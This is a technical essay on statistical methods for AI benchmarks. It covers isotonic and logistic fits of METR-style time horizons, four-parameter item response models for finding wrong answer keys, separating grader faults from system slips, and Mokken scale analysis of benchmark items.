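Medical researchers have long used isotonic regression to find the dose at which a given proportion of patients respond, which is the same calculation as finding a horizon. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) describes the method's drawbacks, including the flat stretches that pooling leaves in the fit. If a system's fitted success rate is exactly 50% for tasks of two to eight hours, every length in that range is a 50% horizon. A slight improvement raises the stretch above 50% and moves the horizon to eight hours or beyond, while one more failure moves it back to two. The horizon moves in the right direction, but the size of the jump is a poor measure of how much the system has changed.

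Isotonic regression also gives no values between the observed task lengths. Oron and Flournoy consider straight lines between the fitted points the safest way to fill the gaps, and this keeps the guarantee. These lines cannot extend the curve past the longest task. The standard curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 20% horizon of about 123 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the suite. An isotonic fit would give no figure for that horizon. If a system still succeeded on more than half of the longest tasks, the fit would give only a lower bound for its 50% horizon.

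Flexibility also reduces precision. Dai and colleagues explain that the typical error of isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations, compared with n^(−1/2) for a parametric curve of the correct shape. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data with isotonic regression, compared with four times for the parametric curve. Their bounds on bias also exclude a stretch at each end of the data, including the short-task end, where evaluators look for a horizon at high reliability.

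Kwa gave similar practical reasons for keeping the logistic curve. METR did not have enough tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Its analysis also runs about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for confidence intervals, so a slower method would be inconvenient.

Oron and Flournoy propose centered isotonic regression to remove the flat stretches. It replaces each one with a single point at the average position of the pooled data and draws straight lines between the points. In their simulations, this substantially reduced estimation error when the data violated the expected order. For benchmark scores, however, it again allows better results to lower the horizon. Suppose equal groups of tasks lasting 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes have success rates of 100%, 60%, 60% and 20%. The method merges the two middle groups into a point at eight minutes, and the line from 100% to 60% gives a 70%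 horizon of 4.8 minutes. If success on the four-minute tasks rises to 61%, the groups no longer merge. The line then reaches 61% at four minutes, and the 70% horizon falls to 2.9 minutes. Ordinary isotonic regression with straight lines between the points would raise it slightly, from 2.8 minutes to 2.9.

### When two systems' curves cross

Separate slopes cause another violation of order, this time between systems. The AI system with the longer 50% horizon can have the shorter 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changed places in this way when METR first published their results:

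| AI system | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that Opus 4.5 stood out mainly on longer tasks. The slopes implied by these horizons are 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.85 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curves cross at a task length of about 46 minutes, where both systems succeed about 74% of the time. At any higher success rate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the longer horizon. At 99%, the formula gives a horizon of 45 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and seven seconds for Opus 4.5.

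The data are too weak to establish that the two systems differ in this way. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 1 hour 15 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes, and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The five-minute gap between their 80% horizons is well within the noise, and Kwa advises against caring whether one system is 10% or 20% ahead of another. Failures on very short tasks may also partly explain the shallow slope of Opus 4.5.

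A shared slope makes such reversals impossible. Every system's 80% horizon is then the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the ranking is the same at every success rate. This is convenient for a leaderboard, but it would hide any difference between a system that is dependable on short work and one that sometimes completes very long tasks. Isotonic fits don't impose a single ranking, since two of them can cross wherever the data do. Evaluators can test the assumption that one order holds at every success rate, much as psychometricians test double monotonicity for test items.

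### A horizon defined by human performance

Small differences in slope matter most for a measure that the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes. Its author objects to using a fixed success rate for tasks of every length, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. A logistic curve fitted to METR's human testers falls to 22% success on 16-hour tasks and has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. The post therefore defines an AI system's horizon as the task length at which its success curve meets the human one. The system is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than that.

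Write each curve's log-odds as a − b log₂ t, with t in minutes, so that b is the drop in log-odds for each doubling of task length. The curves meet at

log₂ t = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is 0.58, while the human values are 2.55 and 0.39. With unrounded values, the GPT-5 and human curves meet at 269 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they meet at 440 minutes.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the two fitted success curves meet at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Its slope b was 0.40, almost the same as the human value, so the denominator, which is the difference between the slopes, was close to zero. If that difference was 0.02, increasing it to 0.03 would bring the meeting point down to about 110 years. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and notes that both fitted success rates are close to zero at such lengths. Its more modest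 conclusion is that Opus 4.5 was, on average, more reliable than METR's testers at every task length in the suite.

That conclusion depends heavily on the human testers, who METR thinks had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post repeats the calculation assuming that better-motivated people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, a little more than twice the measured rate. This makes the human curve much flatter and reduces the horizon of Opus 4.5 from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, which puts it below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 39.4 minutes. The projected date at which AI systems overtake people at every task length moves much less, from September to December 2026.

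Better results on easy tasks can reduce this horizon far more than they reduce METR's. This example again assumes that the slopes for Opus 4.5 and the human testers differ by 0.02. If Opus 4.5's fitted success rises from 96.5% to 96.9% on one-minute tasks and stays at 72% on one-hour tasks, its curve becomes steep enough to double that difference. The two curves then meet at about ten years instead of 840,000 years.

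## Finding wrong answer keys with the upper asymptote

Because the 4PL gives each item its own ceiling, benchmark reviewers can use low ceilings to find items whose answer keys may be wrong.

In a statistical model without ceilings, an item with a wrong answer key looks difficult instead. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared fitted difficulties with an earlier re-annotation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The re-annotation had found errors in 374 of 5,984 items. The items with errors had an average fitted difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest.

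### Earlier item ceilings

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used a 4PL with the guessing rate set to zero. They called the ceiling λ an item's feasibility and interpreted 1 − λ as the prevalence of annotation errors that make items unsolvable. They fitted the model to the answers of 161 AI systems on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. One question with a low λ asks for two types of Turing machines, but its answer key omits five types.

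They also checked 60 items by hand, chosen by difficulty, discrimination or prediction error. They chose none for low feasibility (λ), so the check provides little evidence of how well λ finds wrong answer keys. Negative discrimination, where weaker systems do better on an item than stronger ones, did predict bad items.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated all four parameters with a neural network, using 12 AI systems and 41,871 items. Adding parameters did not steadily improve the network's predictions. Accuracy on held-out answers was 79.5% with one parameter per item, 75.6% with two, 79.7% with three and 80.0% with four. With one of the traditional estimation methods, the four-parameter version was the least accurate.

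*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for the ceiling in a larger comparison, with 189 AI systems and 31,554 items. Adding a ceiling to the three-parameter model raised accuracy only from 82.27% to 82.32% and made the predicted probabilities very slightly worse. This doesn't rule out using a ceiling to find wrong answer keys, because a parameter that matters for only a few percent of items can't raise average accuracy much.

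### A fit in two stages

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 AI systems to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics: GPQA Diamond and adapted versions of MATH and GSM8K. The other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) show a system two or four responses to a prompt, and the key marks one as the best. Six of the systems are reward models, trained to score other systems' responses.

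Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 137 items with a tied or invalid most common answer, and 1,685 on which every system other than the reward models gave the same answer. A 4PL for the remaining 19,164 items has nearly 80,000 parameters. Estimating them all at once is difficult, and bad keys can distort the ability scale. They therefore split the work:

1. Estimate the systems' abilities from the 16,300 items on which success goes along with success on the rest of the same benchmark subset (a correlation above 0.2). At this stage, every ceiling is 1, the lower asymptote is the chance of guessing right, and all items in a subset share one discrimination.
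2. Hold the abilities fixed and fit a discrimination, a difficulty and both asymptotes to each of the 19,164 items separately.

Fixing the abilities also prevents a change in the ability scale from hiding a change in the ceilings, but only by assumption, since the first stage sets every ceiling to 1.

Of the 19,164 items, 12,357 have a fitted ceiling above 0.999 and 151 have one below 0.001. Without a prior, the best-fitting ceiling is 1 when all the strongest systems match the key and 0 when none do. The ceiling therefore cannot rank the items within either group, so a reviewer with limited time cannot use it to decide which to check first.

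The fit can also settle on the wrong curve. A 4PL curve slopes downwards when its upper asymptote is below its lower one. Moving from a rising curve to a falling one may require passing through a flat curve that fits worse than either, so the result depends on the starting curve. On one mislabelled RewardBench 2 item, the free fit gave a ceiling of 0.73, which is not especially suspicious. When Land and Bikel started the same fit from a falling curve, it ended at one.

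### Comparing a ceiling of 0 with a ceiling of 1

Land and Bikel avoid both problems by fitting each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. With d = 1, the curve rises from c to 1 as ability increases. With d = 0, the 4PL formula becomes

P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b)))

which falls from c to 0. The comparison therefore tests whether stronger systems agree with the key more often than weaker ones or less often. The falling curve has the same shape as one with a negative discrimination, the warning sign that Rodriguez and colleagues had found useful.

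The indicator is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, averaged over systems:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive value means the falling curve fits better. If all 114 systems answered an item and Δℓ is 0.05, the falling curve makes their combined results about 300 times as probable as the rising one does. Unlike the raw ceiling, Δℓ rarely produces ties, so it can rank the whole list.

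To measure how well the ranking works, Land and Bikel needed to know which keys were really wrong. Reading about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge the keys. For each item, GPT-5.4 read arguments from up to three strong systems for the key and up to three for the leading alternative. It then classed the key as correct, wrong or subjective, meaning that more than one answer was defensible. GPQA questions require expert knowledge, so Land and Bikel instead counted all its keys as correct.

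By these labels, 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items had wrong keys. The table compares the indicator with several alternatives. Average precision summarizes the whole ranking and equals 1 if every item with a wrong key ranks above every item with a correct one. Both measures exclude the subjective items.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Precision in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0 compared with ceiling of 1 | 0.843 | 95.0% |
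| Disagreement with the key among the ten ablest systems | 0.761 | 91.5% |
| Lowest ceiling, 4PL fitted in one stage | 0.718 | 89.5% |
| Classifier trained on the four item parameters | 0.717 | 90.0% |
| Lowest ceiling, 4PL fitted in two stages | 0.703 | 87.0% |
| Lowest discrimination, two-parameter model | 0.642 | 72.5% |
| Disagreement with the key among all systems | 0.533 | 73.5% |

The raw ceiling is worse at finding wrong keys than a count of how many of the ten most able systems disagree with the key. The two-stage fit does not improve the raw ceiling, so most of the gain comes from comparing the two fixed ceilings. Other screening methods don't use ceilings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses correlations between items, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses measures related to monotone models.

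Further down the list, more of the flagged items are subjective. Δℓ is positive for 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. If subjective items count as bad, 81% of the 874 are bad, compared with 3% of the items the method does not flag.

Both the ranking and the reference labels depend on the judgment of strong AI systems, which is the main weakness of this evidence. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 systems. Removing it hardly changed the ranking and left precision in the top 100 at 98%, so its own answers do not explain the result. But if strong systems share a mistaken belief, they will disagree with a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may agree with them. Land and Bikel also read every item with Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes endorsed a key that they would have called subjective.

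The method needs a fairly large and varied set of systems. With 57 systems, precision in the top 100 was 97%. It fell to 90% with 29 systems, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

### How the bad labels arose

Land and Bikel trace the bad labels to three sources. The most common is a mechanical rule for constructing or checking items. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether reward models score style above substance. Its hard items pair a shortened version of a good response with a long, well-formatted response that contains a planted error. The shortening sometimes removes the substance. In one item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and the response marked as better only restates the request in one sentence. The indicator flags 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat items and 15% of the easy ones. Automatic tests can also produce bad labels, by marking code as correct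 when it has a bug they don't check for.

Other errors come from older benchmarks. One JudgeBench item asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but a later benchmark, MMLU-Pro, turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and marked 198.7 metres as correct. JudgeBench copied that key. It pairs a response of 198.7 with one of 202.7 and marks the first as correct, though both are wrong.

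Finally, some items have no single best answer. In one GSM8K problem, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. With three paid hours, the total is $75 if each later hour costs twice as much as the first, and $105 if the price doubles every hour. The answer key is $75, but most of the AI systems answered $105.

Wrong keys can also raise a system's score. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with a high score on RewardBench 2, matched the wrong key on 78% of the detected mislabels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference data, which may have included benchmark items, and they may also have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not examine the training data, so they treat the high match rate as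 a reason to investigate, not as proof. If either explanation is right, correcting the keys would lower this system's score and raise the scores of most others.

### Separating item faults from system slips

A low ceiling on one item is strong evidence against its key only when other items have high ceilings. It is harder to say how much of a small, general shortfall comes from the items and how much from the systems. A formula that gives each its own factor shows why:

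Pᵢⱼ = (1 − eᵢ)(1 − lⱼ)σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here eᵢ is the probability that the grader of item i rejects correct work, and lⱼ is system j's slip rate. The formula leaves out guessing and assumes that wrong rejections and slips are independent.

Multiplying every 1 − eᵢ by some number k and dividing every 1 − lⱼ by the same k leaves every predicted success rate unchanged. The data can therefore show that one system slips more than another, or that one item rejects more correct work than another, but not the overall rate of slips or wrongful rejections, however many systems and items are tested. If every system slips on 1% of tasks and the graders are perfect, the results look the same as if no system ever slips and every grader rejects 1% of correct work.

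Since no probability can exceed 1, the data do set limits. If the most reliable system passes 97% of its runs on the least faulty of the easy items, its slip rate could be anything from 0 to 3%.

A set of audited tasks supplies the missing anchor. If careful checking establishes that a group of easy tasks accepts all correct work, eᵢ is zero for those tasks and k has to be 1. The failure rates on them are then the systems' slip rates, and the faults in the other tasks follow by division:

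| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on audited easy tasks | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Success on other easy tasks | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| Second rate divided by first | 0.98 | 0.98 |

System A slips on 2% of tasks and system B on 5%, and the graders of the unaudited tasks reject about 2% of correct work. If the two ratios differed by more than chance could explain, the formula would be wrong. They could differ if a grader rejects a style of solution that only one system uses, or if one system has learned the wrong answer keys, as Skywork's reward model may have done.

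One audited task is enough in principle to determine k, but an evaluator needs many in practice because slips are rare. The audited tasks also have to cause slips about as often as the other easy tasks do. Errors that the audit misses count as slips, so if the audited graders still reject 0.5% of correct work, every estimated slip rate will be about half a percentage point too high. An auditor who discards tasks because good systems fail them will remove some of the slips along with the bad keys.

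Completely wrong keys cause less trouble here than partly faulty graders. If an open-ended task has a wrong key, eᵢ is 1 and all correct work fails, whichever system produced it. The task contains no information about slip rates, but an evaluator can see that no system passes it. An evaluator can't spot a test that rejects one in 20 correct solutions this way, because systems still pass it.

### What repeated runs add

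Repeated runs help distinguish occasional failures from permanent ones. A system that fails independently on 2% of runs would fail all eight runs at a task about once in 40 trillion times. If it fails all eight, the cause is a wrong key, a lack of ability, or a mistake that the system makes every time.

With more runs, we can estimate each Pᵢⱼ more precisely, but we still can't determine the unknown multiplier k, because it cancels out of Pᵢⱼ.

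Repeated runs may also add little information of any kind. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven AI systems judge ten times whether each response agreed with a reference answer. On a sample with about equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the correlation between runs on the same item was 0.50 to 0.93. Ten runs therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. Under their statistical model, even an unlimited number of runs would give no more information than two independent ones. Judging answers is a different task from solving problems, but METR's repeated runs are also strongly correlated.

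Their model estimates the systems' error rates without knowing the true answers. When the correlation between runs is also unknown, five runs per item are enough to identify the parameters for almost all parameter values. If every run on an item gives the same result, no number of runs is enough.

Identification is much easier when the true answers are known for some of the items, and two runs per item are then enough. These labelled items serve the same purpose as the audited tasks. Zhang and Martinez allow their selection to depend on known characteristics of the items, but not otherwise on the true answers or the systems' ratings. A benchmark auditor can meet that condition by choosing tasks at random before looking at any results.

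### Unsolved tasks that look mislabelled

Even with perfect knowledge of the slip rates, an evaluator can't tell from failures alone whether a task has a bad key or is beyond every system tested. When ability is far below an item's difficulty, the logistic function is almost the same as an exponential. Apart from the slip factor, the success rate is then approximately

(1 − e) × exp(a(θ − b)) = exp(a(θ − b′)), where b′ = b − ln(1 − e)/a

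A fault in an item can't be distinguished from extra difficulty unless the data include systems able to solve the task. With a discrimination of 1, for example, a grader that rejects half of all correct work has the same effect on the other systems' results as raising the difficulty by 0.69.

This probably explains the low feasibility that Zhou and colleagues report for difficult benchmarks. The average ceiling was 0.50 on TheoremQA and 0.64 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.95 on the much easier ARC-C. They attribute low values mainly to flawed or ambiguous questions. But ranking their 11 benchmarks by feasibility gives almost the same order as ranking them by easiness, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Their 12 systems, which included Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were also weaker than the best ones available to Land and Bikel, whose indicator flagged only six of 165 GPQA items.

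Multiple-choice questions can separate the two cases. On a four-option question that is too hard for everyone, systems that guess are right about 25% of the time. If the question is solvable but has a wrong key, strong systems find the true answer and score well below 25%, which the indicator detects.

A tempting wrong option can still make the method flag a correct key. Land and Bikel think this explains the six GPQA items, on which weak systems answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. They acknowledge that a wrong key could produce the same pattern of responses. They count the six as false alarms only because they assumed all GPQA keys are correct.

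Most tasks on METR's success curves are open-ended, so guessing rarely succeeds. Both weak and strong systems fail a task with a wrong key, so the indicator has no fall in success to detect unless the faulty grader accepts the mistakes that weaker systems make.

Hand checks show that the meaning of universal or frequent failure varies greatly between benchmarks:

- Land and Bikel examined 27 items on which every system except the reward models disagreed with the key. They judged 22 of them mislabelled and five subjective.
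- Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, tested 12 AI systems on 23,250 questions about images. All 12 failed 695 of the questions, and manual checks confirmed defects in 27.8% of those.
- OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of software tasks that AI systems often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

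A reviewer who assumed that every unsolved task was broken would have been right about all the first group but could have discarded hundreds of sound questions from the second. Very hard tasks are also hard for people to check. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them.

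## Mokken scaling and monotone screening of benchmark items

Land and Bikel's indicator finds suspicious items by comparing two logistic curves. A simpler approach, which needs no formula for the curve, is to check only whether systems that do well on the rest of a benchmark also do well on the item. Robert Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, described this approach in a 1971 book on measurement scales. As van Schuur explains in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, the approach grew out of the older Guttman scale, on which anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one.

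### Curves of any shape

Mokken's basic model, monotone homogeneity, makes three assumptions:

1. One underlying ability accounts for the relations between items.
2. Once that ability is known, the result on one item reveals nothing about the result on another. This is local independence.
3. On every item, the probability of success never falls as ability rises.

As long as they never fall, item curves can have any shape and may cross, as Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021) explain in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*. An item's curve can level off at 98% or 60%, rise in steps, or stay flat. The two-, three- and four-parameter logistic models are special cases, provided their curves rise.

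Under these assumptions, systems that solve one item should solve another at least as often as average, because success on both rises with the same ability. The correlation between the two items therefore can't be negative, which evaluators can test. The proof in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses only local independence and rising curves, so the test also works for items with different slopes and ceilings. The paper makes a much stronger assumption, that a system's average score contains all the information in its results about its ability, which is true only in the Rasch model.

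### Guttman errors and the coefficient H

A Guttman error occurs when a system fails an easier item and solves a harder one. "Easier" here means that more systems solve it. These are the results of eight imaginary AI systems on four tasks:

| System | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
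| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| 5 | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| 6 | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| 7 | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| 8 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

Only system 1 makes Guttman errors. It fails the one-minute task but solves the three harder ones, which counts as three errors, one for each harder task solved.

Some errors would occur by chance even if results on different tasks were unrelated. Two of the eight systems fail the one-minute task and five solve the 15-minute task, so chance alone would produce 8 × 2/8 × 5/8 = 1.25 errors for that pair. The total for all six pairs is 4.375. The scalability coefficient H, which the psychologist Jane Loevinger introduced in the 1940s, compares the two totals:

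H = 1 − observed errors / expected errors = 1 − 3/4.375 = 0.31

Counting only the pairs that include a particular task gives that task's own coefficient:

| Task | Observed errors | Expected errors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 2.25 | −0.33 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 2.75 | 0.64 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 1.25 | 0.20 |

*Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) gives an equivalent definition of H, as the covariance between two items divided by the largest covariance they could have, given how many respondents pass each one. If a share p of systems solves the easier item and a share q solves the harder one, the largest possible covariance is q(1 − p), which is also the expected rate of Guttman errors. The actual covariance is q(1 − p) minus the observed error rate.

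By convention, a set of items with H below 0.3 doesn't form a scale. Values from 0.3 to 0.4 indicate a weak scale, 0.4 to 0.5 a medium one, and anything higher a strong one. Each item's coefficient should also be above 0.3.

By these rules, the four tasks form a weak scale and the one-minute task should be dropped, both because of a single failure by system 1. Without that failure, H would have been 1. If the failure was a slip, the task is sound. Dropping the task would also raise H to 1, but it would remove the only evidence that a strong system slips.

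Monotone homogeneity implies that all these coefficients lie between 0 and 1 in the whole population of respondents, but in a small sample one slip can push a coefficient below zero. Sijtsma and van der Ark met a similar problem in a 15-item questionnaire about climbing stairs that 759 patients had filled in. An automatic procedure excluded one item because its coefficient with another item was −0.058, but they kept it because the standard error was 0.417.

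### What H leaves out

H measures how consistently items rank the systems, but it is a poor guide to how high the item curves go. Suppose half of the systems can do every task and the other half can do none. If the capable systems succeed on 95% of their attempts, H is 0.90. If they succeed on only 70%, H is still 0.54, which counts as a strong scale. A benchmark on which every grader rejects 30% of correct work could therefore be rated a strong scale.

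H also depends on which systems take the test. If they all had the same ability, local independence would make every covariance zero, and H would be zero however good the items were. A low H among a few closely matched frontier systems is therefore weak evidence against the benchmark. Adding weaker systems would raise H without changing the items.

### Checking a curve with the rest score

H summarizes a whole item in one number, so it can miss a curve that rises and then falls. To check the shape, analysts plot success on the item against the rest score, which is a respondent's total on all the other items. They leave out the item itself because solving it would raise the total and make the curve look steeper than it is. They then group respondents with similar rest scores and check that the success rate never falls from one group to a higher one.

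Different faults produce different patterns:

- If an item has a ceiling of 95%, its success rate rises and then levels off. This isn't a violation.
- If a multiple-choice item has a wrong key, the success rate falls as the rest score rises, so this check detects the fault, as Land and Bikel's indicator does.
- If an open-ended task has a wrong key, the success rate may be zero in every group, and a flat line satisfies the check.

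In the small table, success on the one-minute task falls from 100% to 0% between the two highest rest scores, but the top group contains only system 1. Larger groups prevent such false alarms but hide local dips. According to Stochl and colleagues, for samples under 250 the R package mokken by default makes each group a third of the sample, with a minimum of 50 respondents. Land and Bikel's 114 systems would form at most two groups. The check would compare the weaker half with the stronger half, and could miss an item that only the very best systems fail.

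### Items whose curves cross

Mokken's stricter model, double monotonicity, also requires that item curves don't cross. If one task is easier than another for a weak system, it must not be harder for a strong system.

The manual of the mokken package, *Conducts Mokken Scale Analysis*, lists two checks for whether item curves cross. Method Restscore takes two items, groups respondents by their total on the remaining items, and looks for groups in which the usual order of difficulty reverses. Method Pmatrix adds a third item. If the curves don't cross, the share of respondents who solve the third item and the easier of the two should be at least as large as the share who solve the third item and the harder one.

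Swapping the rows and columns of the results table before calculating H gives a related coefficient, Hᵀ. It measures how much respondents agree on which items are harder, and analysts use the same cut-offs as for H. For the eight imaginary systems, Hᵀ is 0.43.

Real questionnaires often fail these checks. Stochl and colleagues found no crossings in two six-item scales of well-being and distress, but four of the 14 items in another well-being scale violated double monotonicity. Sijtsma and van der Ark write that a whole set of items rarely has the same order for all respondents, and their stair-climbing items had no such order.

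### Human time as an outside order

Requiring success to fall as human time rises is a form of double monotonicity. A ten-minute task must then be at least as easy as a two-hour task for every system, so the two tasks' curves can't cross when plotted against ability. Mokken's method orders the tasks by the systems' results, whereas a success curve orders them by human time.

Monotone homogeneity also requires a more able system to do at least as well on every task. Its average success is then at least as high at every task length, so two systems' success curves can't cross. If the apparent crossing between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 46 minutes were real, no single ability could account for both systems' results.

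An order based on human time can fail in two ways, which call for different responses. The table gives imaginary success rates for two systems:

| Case | Task | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems agree | 5 minutes | 20% | 50% |
| | 1 hour | 40% | 80% |
| Systems disagree | 5 minutes | 60% | 70% |
| | 1 hour | 40% | 80% |

In the upper case, the one-hour task is easier for both systems. The tasks have a consistent order, but ranking them by human time gives the wrong one. An evaluator could estimate difficulty from the results instead, but could then no longer express ability in hours. In the lower case, the task that is harder for one system is easier for the other, so no correction to the human times could make both success curves fall as human time increases. The stronger system does better on every task in both cases, so neither violates monotone homogeneity.

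For individual tasks, the human order clearly fails. Among METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always passed some and always failed others. Unless every task it passed was shorter than every task it failed, some longer tasks were easier for it than shorter ones. An isotonic success curve is a weaker assumption, because it allows such reversals as variation around an average that falls with task length.

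### What a total score can tell

If monotone homogeneity holds and each item is scored pass or fail, ranking respondents by the number of items they pass also ranks them by ability, apart from random error, without the need to estimate abilities or choose a curve. Stochl and colleagues add that the expected order is the same for any selection of items from the pool. An evaluator could therefore withdraw tasks that had leaked into training data and still expect the same ranking, although random error would affect it more with fewer tasks.

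The result applies only to the order of the systems' abilities. If three systems solve 40, 60 and 80 of 100 tasks, the third is probably the most able and the first the least. The equal gaps in their scores don't imply equal gaps in ability, because the benchmark may have many tasks of one difficulty and few of another. An ability scale stretched in any way that preserves the order would fit the results just as well.

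For the same reason, monotone homogeneity alone can't provide a time horizon. A horizon needs a scale in minutes or hours, which has to come from the times humans take on the tasks. The model also doesn't predict success on tasks harder than any in the benchmark. An item's curve can rise or stay flat beyond the ability of the most capable system tested without violating any of the three assumptions.

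### Recovering the curves themselves

Analysts can also estimate each item's whole curve without choosing a formula. The 4PL's identification problem then recurs in a more general form, so they have to fix the distribution of ability first. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (He, 2023) assumes that ability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which makes it a percentile rank.

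Even then, different sets of curves can predict the same answers if a test has few items. In 2001, Douglas proved that any two sets of rising curves that predict the same answers must become almost identical as the number of items grows. But the proof assumed that every curve runs from 0 to 1 and that its slope stays within fixed limits over the whole range of ability. This excluded many standard models, including the 4PL.

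The 2023 extension limits the slopes only away from the ends of the range and lets each curve level off at its own lower and upper asymptotes, so it covers 4PL models whose parameters stay within fixed bounds. For ceilings, the important condition is that all the curves come close to their upper limits by some common percentile below the top. A growing supply of items that even the most able respondents find hard would break this condition.

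In the earlier example of an item with a ceiling of either 90% or 100%, both accounts give each respondent the same percentile rank and the same chance of success, so on the percentile scale they are one curve that levels off at 90%. The theorem identifies how often the most able members of the population succeed, but not whether their failures are slips or whether someone more able than all of them would never fail.

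The theorem also assumes that the exact probability of every answer pattern is known, which would require unlimited respondents. Benchmarks can have thousands of items, but evaluators often have results from fewer than 100 systems.

Simulations give a better idea of what flexibility costs with limited data. Sato and Takano (2017), in *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory*, compared a two-parameter logistic model with one that required only rising curves. They also tried a compromise that keeps each curve fairly close to a logistic shape. In some simulations all the true curves were logistic. In others, half of them had a flat point partway up. The table gives the typical error of the estimated curves in percentage points:

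| Data | True curves | Two-parameter logistic | Monotone only | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 30 items | All logistic | 3.1 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 people, 30 items | Half not logistic | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 3,000 people, 60 items | All logistic | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 people, 60 items | Half not logistic | 8.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

When the logistic model's shape is wrong, more data hardly reduces its error, though it does reduce the monotone model's. With the smaller data set, the compromise is much safer than the monotone model, whichever curves are true. None of the true curves had a ceiling below 100%, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would recover such a ceiling.

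### Signed isotonic R²

Finding bad items takes less data than estimating their curves. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue propose a coefficient for this purpose in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. For each pair of items, they use isotonic regression to find the monotone function that best predicts the results on one item from those on the other. They calculate R², the share of the variance that this function explains, and make it negative if the two items are negatively related. An item's score is the average of these signed R² values over all the other items, and reviewers start with the lowest-scoring items.

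Hardy and colleagues prove that no rising function explains more of the variance than the isotonic fit, because isotonic regression picks the rising function with the smallest squared error. For pass/fail items, the isotonic fit adds nothing to a linear one, because any function of a variable with only two values is a straight line. They confirm in their appendix that the coefficient then equals the squared correlation with its original sign restored. This holds for negatively related items only because the appendix's definition also fits falling functions, since a rising function can't explain any of the variance in those items.

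On a pass/fail benchmark, then, the new method differs from averaging ordinary correlations only in that it squares them first, which gives strong correlations more influence. An item that correlates at 0.3 with every other item scores 0.09. An item that correlates at 0.6 with half of the others and zero with the rest has the same average correlation but scores 0.18. Isotonic regression can make a larger difference when tasks have graded scores.

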